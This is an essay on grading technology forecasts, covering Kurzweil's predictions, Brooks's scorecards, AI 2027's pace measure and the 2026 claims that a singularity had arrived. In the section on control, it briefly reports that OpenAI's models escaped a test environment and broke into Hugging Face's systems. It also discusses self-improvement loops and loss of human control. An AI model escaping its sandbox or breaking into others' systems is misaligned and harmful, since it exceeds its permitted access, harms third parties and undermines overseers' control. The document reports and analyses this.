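How a judge divides the text into predictions can also raise or lower the score. The book says that intelligent roads are in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads are still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Scored separately, they get 50%, but a judge who treated them as one prediction would probably mark it wrong. Splitting can instead lower the score if, for example, four statements depend on one invention that never arrived, because the judge then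 counts four failures instead of one.

The statement about local roads was also very easy to get right. A forecaster can reach almost any success rate by making enough easy predictions, and the volunteers gave no extra credit for difficult ones. Armstrong argued that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions weren't yes-or-no questions. When readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could calculate it. One reader remembered reading the book as a teenager, soon after it came out, and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. Those notes would have made a good baseline, because the reader wrote them before anyone knew the outcomes.

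### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). This time he divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 people made 3,078 assessments. He told them to ignore how easy or specific a prediction was, and to judge the world as it was before the pandemic. The last instruction affected a few statements, such as one about most teaching taking place remotely. About 12% of the assessments were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false".

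To measure disagreement, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the marks for each statement. It would be 0 if every assessor gave the same mark, about 1.4 if the marks were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the assessors said "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, roughly the same as if half had chosen "cannot decide" and half "false". The assessors all agreed on only five statements, several of them about virtual reality, and marked all five false.

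The most divisive statement, with a standard deviation of 1.7, was that computation is "everywhere", so that it is "rarely an issue" if a student has no computer. Assessors could disagree about the meaning of "everywhere" and "rarely", and about whose problem the lack of a computer was. The claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks was second, at 1.6. Armstrong thought this was simply false, but an assessor who had only used recent laptops might have thought it close enough.

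More than 46% of the assessors couldn't decide about a statement that people now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. Scientists had known much of this long before 1999, so it's hard to see what the prediction was. Kurzweil wrote these passages as if he were living in 2019, and some sentences probably only set the scene for later ones. Anyone who grades a story has to decide which sentences count as predictions, and Armstrong included everything phrased as a claim about the future.

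### Right but late

Some of Kurzweil's supporters say he is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. They claim that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that speech recognition and phone translation had only recently become good enough to match his descriptions, and that his predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology.

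If the predictions for 2009 did come true in 2019, there are at least two ways to describe the error. Kurzweil may be ten years too early every time, or he may expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both fit a ten-year forecast that took twenty years. They differ for his forecasts about 2019, which he made twenty years ahead. A constant delay would make those come true in 2029, while a doubling would make them come true in 2039. Armstrong suggests marking the list again in both years. (For the singularity, which Kurzweil predicted in 2005 for 2045, the two corrections give 2055 and 2085.)

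"Right but late" is a new forecast that can fail if it specifies a fixed delay or a fixed ratio, but otherwise it is hardly different from saying that the event will happen some day. Most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they come true, so his score is likely to rise over time even if he had no idea of the timing. A later grading would therefore need a baseline even more than the earlier ones did.

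A judge can allow for small delays by setting a tolerance in advance. The 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used would allow a ten-year forecast to be off by three years. Many of the predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" would pass. A prediction for 2009 that came true in 2019 would fail, because it missed by 100% of its horizon. Kurzweil has less reason than most forecasters to ask for more tolerance. According to IEEE Spectrum, he tells audiences that he began studying rates of change because technology businesses often fail through bad timing. A company that had relied on his dates for self-driving cars would have launched much too early.

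Being "just off on timing" is one of the excuses Tetlock heard from political experts whose predictions had failed. Others said that the conditions for the prediction had never been met, that an unexpected shock had intervened, or that the predicted event had almost happened. Some said that overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it. Any of these can be true in a particular case, but Tetlock became suspicious because the experts who had been wrong found such arguments much more convincing than the experts who had been right.

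### Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and founded several robot companies, one of which has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, because he thought the press and the public believed too much hype. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Brooks (2020) explains that each prediction takes one or more of these forms:

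- "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means that the event will not happen before 2028.
- "BY 2028" means that it will happen by then.
- "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means that it will not happen before 2050.

A prediction with both a NET and a BY date gives a range. Brooks colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

This format is much easier to grade than Kurzweil's prose, but it treats early and late arrivals very differently. A NET prediction is wrong if the robot arrives before the date, but still right if it never arrives. Brooks's three tables contain 53 dates, of which 36 are NET, 6 are NIML, only 10 are BY and one has no label. Someone who believed that none of these technologies would ever exist could have agreed with 42 of the 53.

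Brooks sees the problem, and said in 2020 that he might eventually use pale blue for NET dates that had turned green years earlier if the event still hadn't happened. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he says that two of his predictions about people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, now look "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to check them off in those years as "not wrong". That is correct under his rules, but the dates will mislead readers who take them as estimates of when people will live on Mars. A median date or a probability for each item would have avoided this.

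It would be unfair to call Brooks's predictions easy. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) compares them with twenty forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly from company executives, that he saved in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he says none of those had come true. People also called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He overestimated some technologies, but he was much closer than the people he was arguing with, which is the relevant comparison for a forecaster whose aim was to lower expectations.

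### What Brooks's marking leaves to judgement

In the summer of 2026 Brooks retired his long tables and graded seven predictions early, with dates from 2026 to 2028. That left 19 predictions open, including five marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). His reasons for grading early are mostly good. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxi services would not operate in 50 of the largest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, had services in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

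Still, these marks are partly forecasts, because six of the seven predictions are NET predictions, which can be proved wrong but not right before their dates arrive. The seventh was that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business had paused its flights for two years, and the other wasn't due to start testing its new vehicle until late 2026. Brooks introduces this prediction as one that events have guaranteed to be correct but ends by saying he was too optimistic, and under his own colour rules it is a miss.

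The most important disagreement is over what "driverless" means. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He didn't mark himself wrong, because remote staff give the cars instructions when they get stuck. Instead he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but aren't what people were promised. He no longer counts the prediction as open, so he seems to have settled it under this label.

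In January 2019, Brooks wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He published this strict definition years before Waymo's service could have proved him wrong, so the new category that saved him from a miss is less suspect than it would otherwise be. Whether Waymo's cars meet the definition is arguable, because its staff tell a car what to do but don't steer it, and a passenger would probably say that the car drove itself. For the prediction about 50 cities, Brooks relaxed the definition to include Waymo, which made it harder for him to be right.

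He graded himself more generously on the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", which he expected everyone to recognise between 2023 and 2027. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. He counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as that next big thing and admits he had no idea what it would be. But according to the January scorecard, these models are built on the same kind of networks with many more layers. A strict judge could say they are deep learning, and that nothing beyond it has arrived yet.

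Brooks probably marked another of his predictions too harshly. He predicted that by 2025 there would be conversational agents that could keep long-term context and didn't fall into repeated patterns. He says this was too optimistic because they still lack the memory. Another judge might call the prediction partly right, since ChatGPT has been able to save details from earlier conversations since 2024. Both this harsh mark and the generous one about Waymo fit his view that AI products do less than people think. A judge's opinion of a technology can affect his marks even when he isn't trying to make himself look good.

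The 2020 scorecard gives the date for the first restricted driverless taxi service as NET 2022, but both posts from 2026 give NET 2021. This is probably a copying mistake and doesn't change any marks, but a judge should work from an archived copy of the original to avoid such errors.

In 2025 Brooks added five predictions about what will or won't happen in the decade to 2036, without giving exact dates. One is that the dexterity of deployable humanoid robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". It has a deadline, but "pathetic" will be much harder to judge than a threshold such as 30% of car sales.

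### How the authors of *AI 2027* measured its pace

*AI 2027* combines numbers with a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. The authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. When they published it, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, hoped the story would "rhyme with reality", which is a very loose standard.

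In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses in detail, even when a particular one is unlikely. The AI 2027 scenario was therefore almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so its authors needed a way to grade it that gave credit for being nearly right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, use a measure they call the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. One can write this as

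$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach a value}}{\text{time reality took to reach it}}$$

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, companies reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the pace was about 0.33. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems, the best score in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%. If the scenario's rise was steady, it passed 74.5% after about a fifth of the period, so the pace was about 0.19. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

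In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. The result depends heavily on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%.

An invented example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose the seven computing items have a pace of 1 and the other eight, in four categories, have a pace of 0.55. The average over the 15 items is 0.76, but the average over the five categories is 0.64, because computing counts for a fifth of the total instead of almost half. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that computing power is less informative than measures of what AI can do. Their argument is reasonable, and it is more believable because it led them to report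 a lower figure for their own scenario.

The right baseline for grading AI 2027's coding forecast is hard to settle, because the graph on its website contained an error. The graph showed the length of coding tasks that AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical trajectory from the underlying forecasting model. A judge grading the published forecast would use 0.66, while someone evaluating the model behind it might prefer 1.04.

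The other choice concerns "uplift", meaning how much AI assistance speeds up AI research. After publication, the authors decided that their estimate of uplift for early 2025 had been too high. The AI Futures Project says that it hadn't yet seen a study by METR, a research organisation, which found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Suppose the authors first thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast and would soon make it 1.4 times as fast, but now think the figure went from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift then rose by exactly the amount they forecast, but the measured pace is zero because it has only reached their original starting point. Someone who appears to be one of the authors replied on the blog Second Thoughts that the low figure for uplift is mostly the result of this change of mind, and that calling it slow progress is a little misleading because they were wrong about the starting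 level.

### The August 2026 update

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and the benchmark they had discussed in February was one of the scenario's worst misses. Older predictions do become less useful for measuring current speed, but dropping them may explain part of the change between the February and August figures.

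Lifland and colleagues' biggest miss was their forecast of how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no progress, although they think AI has obviously become more prominent, and they wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, since any proxy can miss what people care about. But forecasters are more likely to look for faults in a measure when the result contradicts their forecast, so Lifland and colleagues were right to keep the item in the grading and count it as an error despite their doubts.

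Pace is a more precise version of "right but late". A pace of 0.5 means that events are happening half as fast as forecast. Pace also produces new dates that can be proved wrong, which most late forecasts don't offer. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo gives this method some weight in his own forecast.

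The calculation assumes that events are following the scenario's path, but more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo recognise this, so they also check whether events are going in a different direction. That check relies largely on the qualitative parts of the scenario.

### Whether the qualitative predictions were right or just easier

Lifland and Kokotajlo went through the 2025 chapters of AI 2027 nearly line by line and concluded, without giving a count, that most qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario said that AI would become especially useful for programming, and that agents for everyday errands, such as ordering food, would struggle to find users. Both seem to have happened, and they count as real successes because an equally informed person could easily have expected the reverse.

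Other predictions were almost certain to come true. For example, AI 2027 says that OpenBrain has a document setting out goals and rules for its AI's behaviour. Its authors admit that AI companies already had such documents in April 2025, and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one".

Several more predictions passed because the authors graded the general idea rather than the details. In the scenario, programmers instructed coding agents through the chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors didn't think this was especially common, but judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. They also approved a sentence saying companies "frequently" update their models. One reader took this to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given it a B or B minus.

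AI 2027 put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. This prediction failed, since its authors' estimate for the real American companies was zero to two months. If AI 2027 had said only that OpenBrain had "a lead over its rivals", its authors could probably have marked the prediction as right. This is only one item, but it is what one would expect if the other sentences passed partly because they were less exact.

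Another, more general reason the qualitative predictions did better is that they can be true at a range of speeds. The scenario described the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. That would probably have been true if progress had been half as fast as in the scenario, or somewhat faster. The description fits a pace of 0.65 as well as a pace of 1, so calling it "on pace" gives no information about speed. The qualitative and quantitative results are therefore compatible, since events were going in roughly the predicted direction but most were happening more slowly than predicted.

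Some sentences had no usable test. One of Lifland and Kokotajlo's readers objected that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" (that is, that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended). The scenario leaves this question open in 2025, so it would be unfair to call the claim a failed prediction.

The narrative predictions did worse in the August update, when the story reached the middle of 2026. In the scenario, China's government had by then merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority. Lifland and colleagues call this section "more of a miss" and say they would probably have heard if this had happened. They also don't think the leading American companies have reached the level of security described in the story. However, they judged the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind "basically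 right", because one measure put the gap at around four months and may understate it. These misses make the earlier successes more credible, because they show that the predictions could turn out wrong and that the authors would say so.

An outside panel could settle much of this by grading sentences from *AI 2027* mixed with sentences that sceptics wrote at the same time, without knowing who wrote which. If the panel graded both sets as mostly true, the good qualitative grades for *AI 2027* would be weak evidence of its authors' foresight.

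### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because Kokotajlo had an earlier success. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", but lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game based on negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not occur.

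The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge. He also gives an impression rather than a score. An independent panel would have to divide the story into statements, as Armstrong did with Kurzweil's book, and decide how to treat sentences that only set the scene. It would also need to know what other people who followed AI closely expected in 2021, since some of the story may have been common opinion among them.

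The listed mistakes show a weakness in using one figure for a scenario's pace. Kokotajlo wrote the post in August 2021 and expected the export restrictions after almost three years, but they came after little more than one, which is a pace of about 2.4 by the formula above. The propaganda didn't appear, so its pace is close to 0. The average of the two is 1.2, so reality would seem slightly ahead of the story, although neither prediction was close.

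## What "singularity" means, and the 2026 claims that it has arrived

*AI 2027* named things to measure, such as a company's value or a test score, which made it possible to calculate how closely events were following its scenario. People who announce a singularity rarely name anything to measure. In 2026 the heads of several large technology companies said that the singularity had arrived or was close. To judge whether they were right, we first have to know which event they meant, because the writers who popularized the idea used the word for different events.

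### A loop of machines designing machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better ones, starting a loop that he named an "intelligence explosion".

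Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a judge can't score his forecast because he gave no exact probability.

His argument also has a gap. A machine that can design a slightly better machine doesn't necessarily start an explosion, because each improvement might be smaller or harder to find than the one before. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), stated the missing condition. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to $k$ others, the first improvement produces a total of

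$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

The total is 2 if $k$ is 0.5 and 10 if $k$ is 0.9, and it grows without limit only if $k$ is at least 1. AI systems could therefore contribute a lot to their own development for years without causing an explosion.

### Intelligence greater than human

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. He thought this might happen in a computer, in a network that "wakes up", in people closely linked to computers, or through biological improvements to the brain. He expected progress to then become so rapid that "our models must be discarded". The word therefore also refers to a limit on what people can predict.

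In the essay's summary, Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the text, he admits that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so he adds a forecast with calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He doesn't give a probability for dates outside that range.

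Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. Improvements in computer hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The levelling off didn't happen. In 2024, Kurzweil reported in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. Few forecasters offer a test like this. The result counts in Vinge's favour, but only slightly, because many people who expected no singularity also expected better chips.

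### A transformation in 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the date of the singularity as 2045. He predicted that technical progress would by then be so fast that people without enhanced intelligence couldn't follow it, and that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform about $10^{26}$ calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power in the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. The ratio of new machine intelligence to human intelligence is then

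$$\frac{10^{9} \times 10^{26}}{10^{26}} = 10^{9}$$

People could check this ratio in 2045, but AI Impacts finds it unclear why a singularity should require a ratio of a billion. By the same calculation, the computers built each year in the early 2030s would already match all human brains, but Kurzweil considers this too small a change to count as a singularity. If he had chosen a ratio of a million, the same figures would have given a date of about 2040.

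The calculation also requires computing power per dollar to double about every five months between the early 2030s and 2045, which is much faster than the growth Kurzweil has reported. He said in 2005 that information technology was doubling in power about every year, and the 11,200-fold gain he reported in 2024 works out to one doubling every 16 or 17 months.

In the 2024 book Kurzweil keeps the date but now describes the singularity as the point at which people connect their brains to computers and gain "millions of times" the computing power that biology gave them. He adds that the word is a metaphor and that he doesn't expect any rate of change to become infinite. If by 2045 companies had built the machines but nobody had connected a brain to them, the 2005 forecast might be right but the 2024 one would be wrong.

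### Three schools and one formula

In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing three separate theories into "Singularity paste". Each has a modest version and a strong one:

- *Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. The modest claim is that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.
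- *The event horizon* is Vinge's. The modest claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it.
- *The intelligence explosion* is Good's, and Yudkowsky's own. The modest claim is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement leads to more than one other, so that intelligence rises very suddenly.

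The modest claims support each other, but the strong ones conflict. Someone who uses Moore's law to predict the computers of 2099, for example, assumes both that the future after superhuman AI is predictable and that superhuman AI won't speed up the improvement of computers. Evidence for one strong claim can therefore be evidence against another. If progress stayed on a smooth curve until 2045, that would support the strong claim about acceleration and count against a sudden explosion. If either result would confirm "the singularity", the prediction rules out very little.

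In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden tried to unify the theories of the singularity. Eden, who runs a London think tank that had studied the subject since 2009, concluded that all careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He still distinguishes two scenarios, one in which AI surpasses people and one in which people use technology to surpass their present selves. Journalists confuse the two scenarios, and the first is often described as a disaster and the second as a paradise.

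The formula helps show what a critic rejects. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but thinks it will be no more of a break than earlier steps in evolution, so by this definition he does not predict a singularity.

The formula is much weaker as a test. Eden lists many quantities that might accelerate, including intelligence, computing power per dollar and economic output, and he allows the discontinuity to last from a few hours to several decades. Two judges could accept the formula and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened, if one looked at computing power per dollar over a year and the other at economic output over a generation.

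### The declarations of 2026 and the replies

On 19 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended the company's annual conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that in his interpretation the singularity "means the era that we're in". Any period fits that definition, so the remark can't be wrong. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis made a slightly more testable claim, that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (McDowell, 2026).

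Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in a 22 July post, which the journalist Harsh Shivam reprinted in *AI singularity explained*. In a podcast interview released three days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but Altman doesn't define the term in the remarks it quotes. He had been more careful in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. According to Shivam, Altman described a "larval version" of self-improvement in that essay and said it wasn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without human help.

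Musk made a stronger claim on 22 November, two days after a researcher announced that he and an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity. Musk didn't say which model he meant.

Shivam counts Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, among the people declaring a singularity because Huang said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". His two statements are compatible, since an AI could match people at most mental work without starting a runaway loop.

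The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that none of the executives had defined the word. Musk didn't define it in his posts, nor did Altman in his remark, but Hassabis did offer a meaning, though not a testable one. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Marcus thinks a singularity must go beyond AGI, and that AI hasn't reached even that. He points to ten tasks that an AGI should perform as well as the best human experts, such as writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. This is a fair test of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at everything, but it is too strict a test of whether AI is speeding up its own development, since that doesn't require writing films.

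The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk's November post by saying that we supposedly have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself in all conditions. According to El Cronista, he added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His reply is a good argument against the claim that AI now surpasses people in general. Like Marcus's, though, it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because an AI that was better than every AI researcher could start one without being able to drive.

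Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected, according to Shivam, that Altman had recently expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That would be an odd forecast if AI had already taken over its own improvement in July 2026. Altman could reply that he meant only that this process had begun, but then his podcast remark would add little to his essay.

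The table compares the older forecasts with the new declarations.

| Claim | Date | What people would observe | What would refute it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, then an explosion | Probably by the end of 2000 | Machines designing ever better machines | No such machine by the date; no deadline for the loop itself | Date missed |
| Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Progress faster than in any earlier technical revolution | No such intelligence by the end of 2030 | Open |
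| Kurzweil, 2005: progress too fast for unenhanced people | 2045 | New computers a billion times as powerful as all human brains in 2005 | Far less computing power, or people still keeping up | Not due |
| Kurzweil, 2024: people merge with AI | Around 2045 | People with millions of times the computing power of a brain | No such people, once somebody defines "around" | Not due |
| Eden: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | By mid-century | All three together | Any of the three missing | Not due |
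| Hassabis: "foothills" | May and June 2026 | People looking back in 2036 and agreeing | People in 2036 disagreeing | Not due |
| Altman: "in the singularity" | July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on the meaning |
| Musk: "in the Singularity", then superintelligence | July and November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on the meaning |

### AI doing AI research

Good's loop is the easiest of these meanings to test now, because AI companies measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic based the percentages on ratings by its own models. The company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

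The two findings fit together. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and that everything else took as long as before. The whole would then take 74% of the original time, so research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Under the same assumption, Claude would have to do half of the work before the pace doubled. The real effect could be larger if Claude also did work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if people spent a lot of time checking its results.

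Shivam collects several other figures from Anthropic. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products. In one test, a model sped up AI training code by an average of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. On an open-ended problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23%.

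These results are impressive, but people chose the safety problem and wrote the rules for scoring it. An ultraintelligent machine would also be better at choosing problems, and Anthropic says its models still have large weaknesses in choosing goals. A test of faster code also has a clear measure of success, which much of AI research lacks. None of the figures is an estimate of $k$, the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. Cunningham and others, also writing in September, judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for an explosion.

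AI companies are also releasing models faster. The time between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186, then to 73, and in 2026 the average gap fell to roughly 60 days. Shivam rightly warns that companies decide what to call a new version for commercial reasons. A firm that released the same improvements in smaller pieces would seem to be speeding up.

Evidence of a loop would be more convincing if a company's progress kept accelerating while its research staff and chip supply stayed the same. Companies are now adding both, so faster progress could have other causes. On the available evidence, therefore, Good's explosion had not happened by the end of 2026. But an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and anyone who thinks the loop will never start should say what figure would change their mind.

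### The Riemann hypothesis and superhuman intelligence

The event that prompted Musk's November post is better evidence of a singularity in Vinge's sense. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Armstrong and colleagues had used proving the hypothesis as their example of an advance that depends on insight. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, told AFP he didn't see the proof coming and doubted that any human was about to find it. Conrey hadn't yet seen a manuscript.

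The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in a programming language that lets computers check each step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the language and its library of mathematics certified the proof within a day. A mathematician at MIT says in Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he also verified it on his own computer. By early December, the institute that offers a $1 million prize for the problem hadn't decided whether to pay, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

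A judge could argue that this satisfies Vinge's definition. He thought the singularity could come about through people working so closely with computers that the people themselves might reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Alpöge guided the project towards a promising approach, Claude then outpaced him, and together they did something that no mathematician had managed in more than 160 years.

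However, Vinge also thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If beating unaided people on a hard intellectual task were enough, the singularity would already have arrived when he made his prediction. Kurzweil's prediction about disappearing computers has the same problem. Vinge must have meant something more, which he describes as superhuman intelligence driving much faster progress of every kind. One proof doesn't show that, though a few years of similar results in many sciences might.

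The proof also resembles what Kurzweil described in 2005, when he said that unenhanced people would be unable to follow technical progress. But mathematicians have accepted a proof like this before. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and the proof had far too many cases for a person to check by hand. People did understand the method used in that proof, which is not yet true of Alpöge's. They may understand his later, and Conrey expects mathematicians to find simpler proofs.

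### Whether AI is out of control

Many descriptions of the singularity include a loss of human control, and some people thought the loss had begun in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Shivam reports that the writer James Barrat agreed with Altman about the singularity and said AI had "slipped from our control". Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that OpenAI had simply failed to isolate its test properly.

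Even if Crowcroft's explanation is right, the incident could still be alarming, but losing control of some programs for a few days is different from losing control of technological change. Marcus, quoted in The Week, argues more broadly that people could still turn AI systems off and that greed is the main reason they don't. If he is right, people can stop AI but still might not, which worried Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A forecaster who predicts that AI will go "beyond human control" should say whether that means people can't stop it or won't.

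### How much depends on the definition

Altman and Musk can be right if "singularity" is defined loosely enough. They are automatically right under Hassabis's definition. They would also be right if a singularity were only a period of accelerating technology, which is close to the oldest use of the word. Vinge quotes a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". But by that definition, the singularity was already under way seventy years before Altman and Musk announced it.

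People can settle much of the question without agreeing on a definition. By December 2026, no machine had surpassed people at every intellectual activity, no company had shown that its AI was improving itself without human direction, and nobody had multiplied the power of their own brain by connecting it to a computer. Someone who says the singularity has arrived and someone who denies it could both accept all of this and disagree mainly about what the word means.

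The choice of meaning affects how the older forecasts are graded. If a judge accepted Musk's claim and dated the singularity to 2026, Vinge's range would be correct, Good's date would be about 25 years too early, and Kurzweil's would be 19 years too late. The rule that Fye and colleagues used would allow Kurzweil an error of 12 years on a forecast made 40 years ahead, so his would count as a miss. A judge who rejected Musk's claim would leave Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts ungraded.

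### Noticing the crossing from inside

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He argues that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. People would therefore feel they had reached a critical point whether or not a singularity had begun, so the feeling is not evidence either way.

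This is a good reason to distrust impressions, including those of people who have waited for the singularity all their lives, as Altman says he has, but it doesn't apply to measurements. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. If the doubling time kept shrinking, researchers could detect this in the data, even if progress felt the same as ever to the people living through it.

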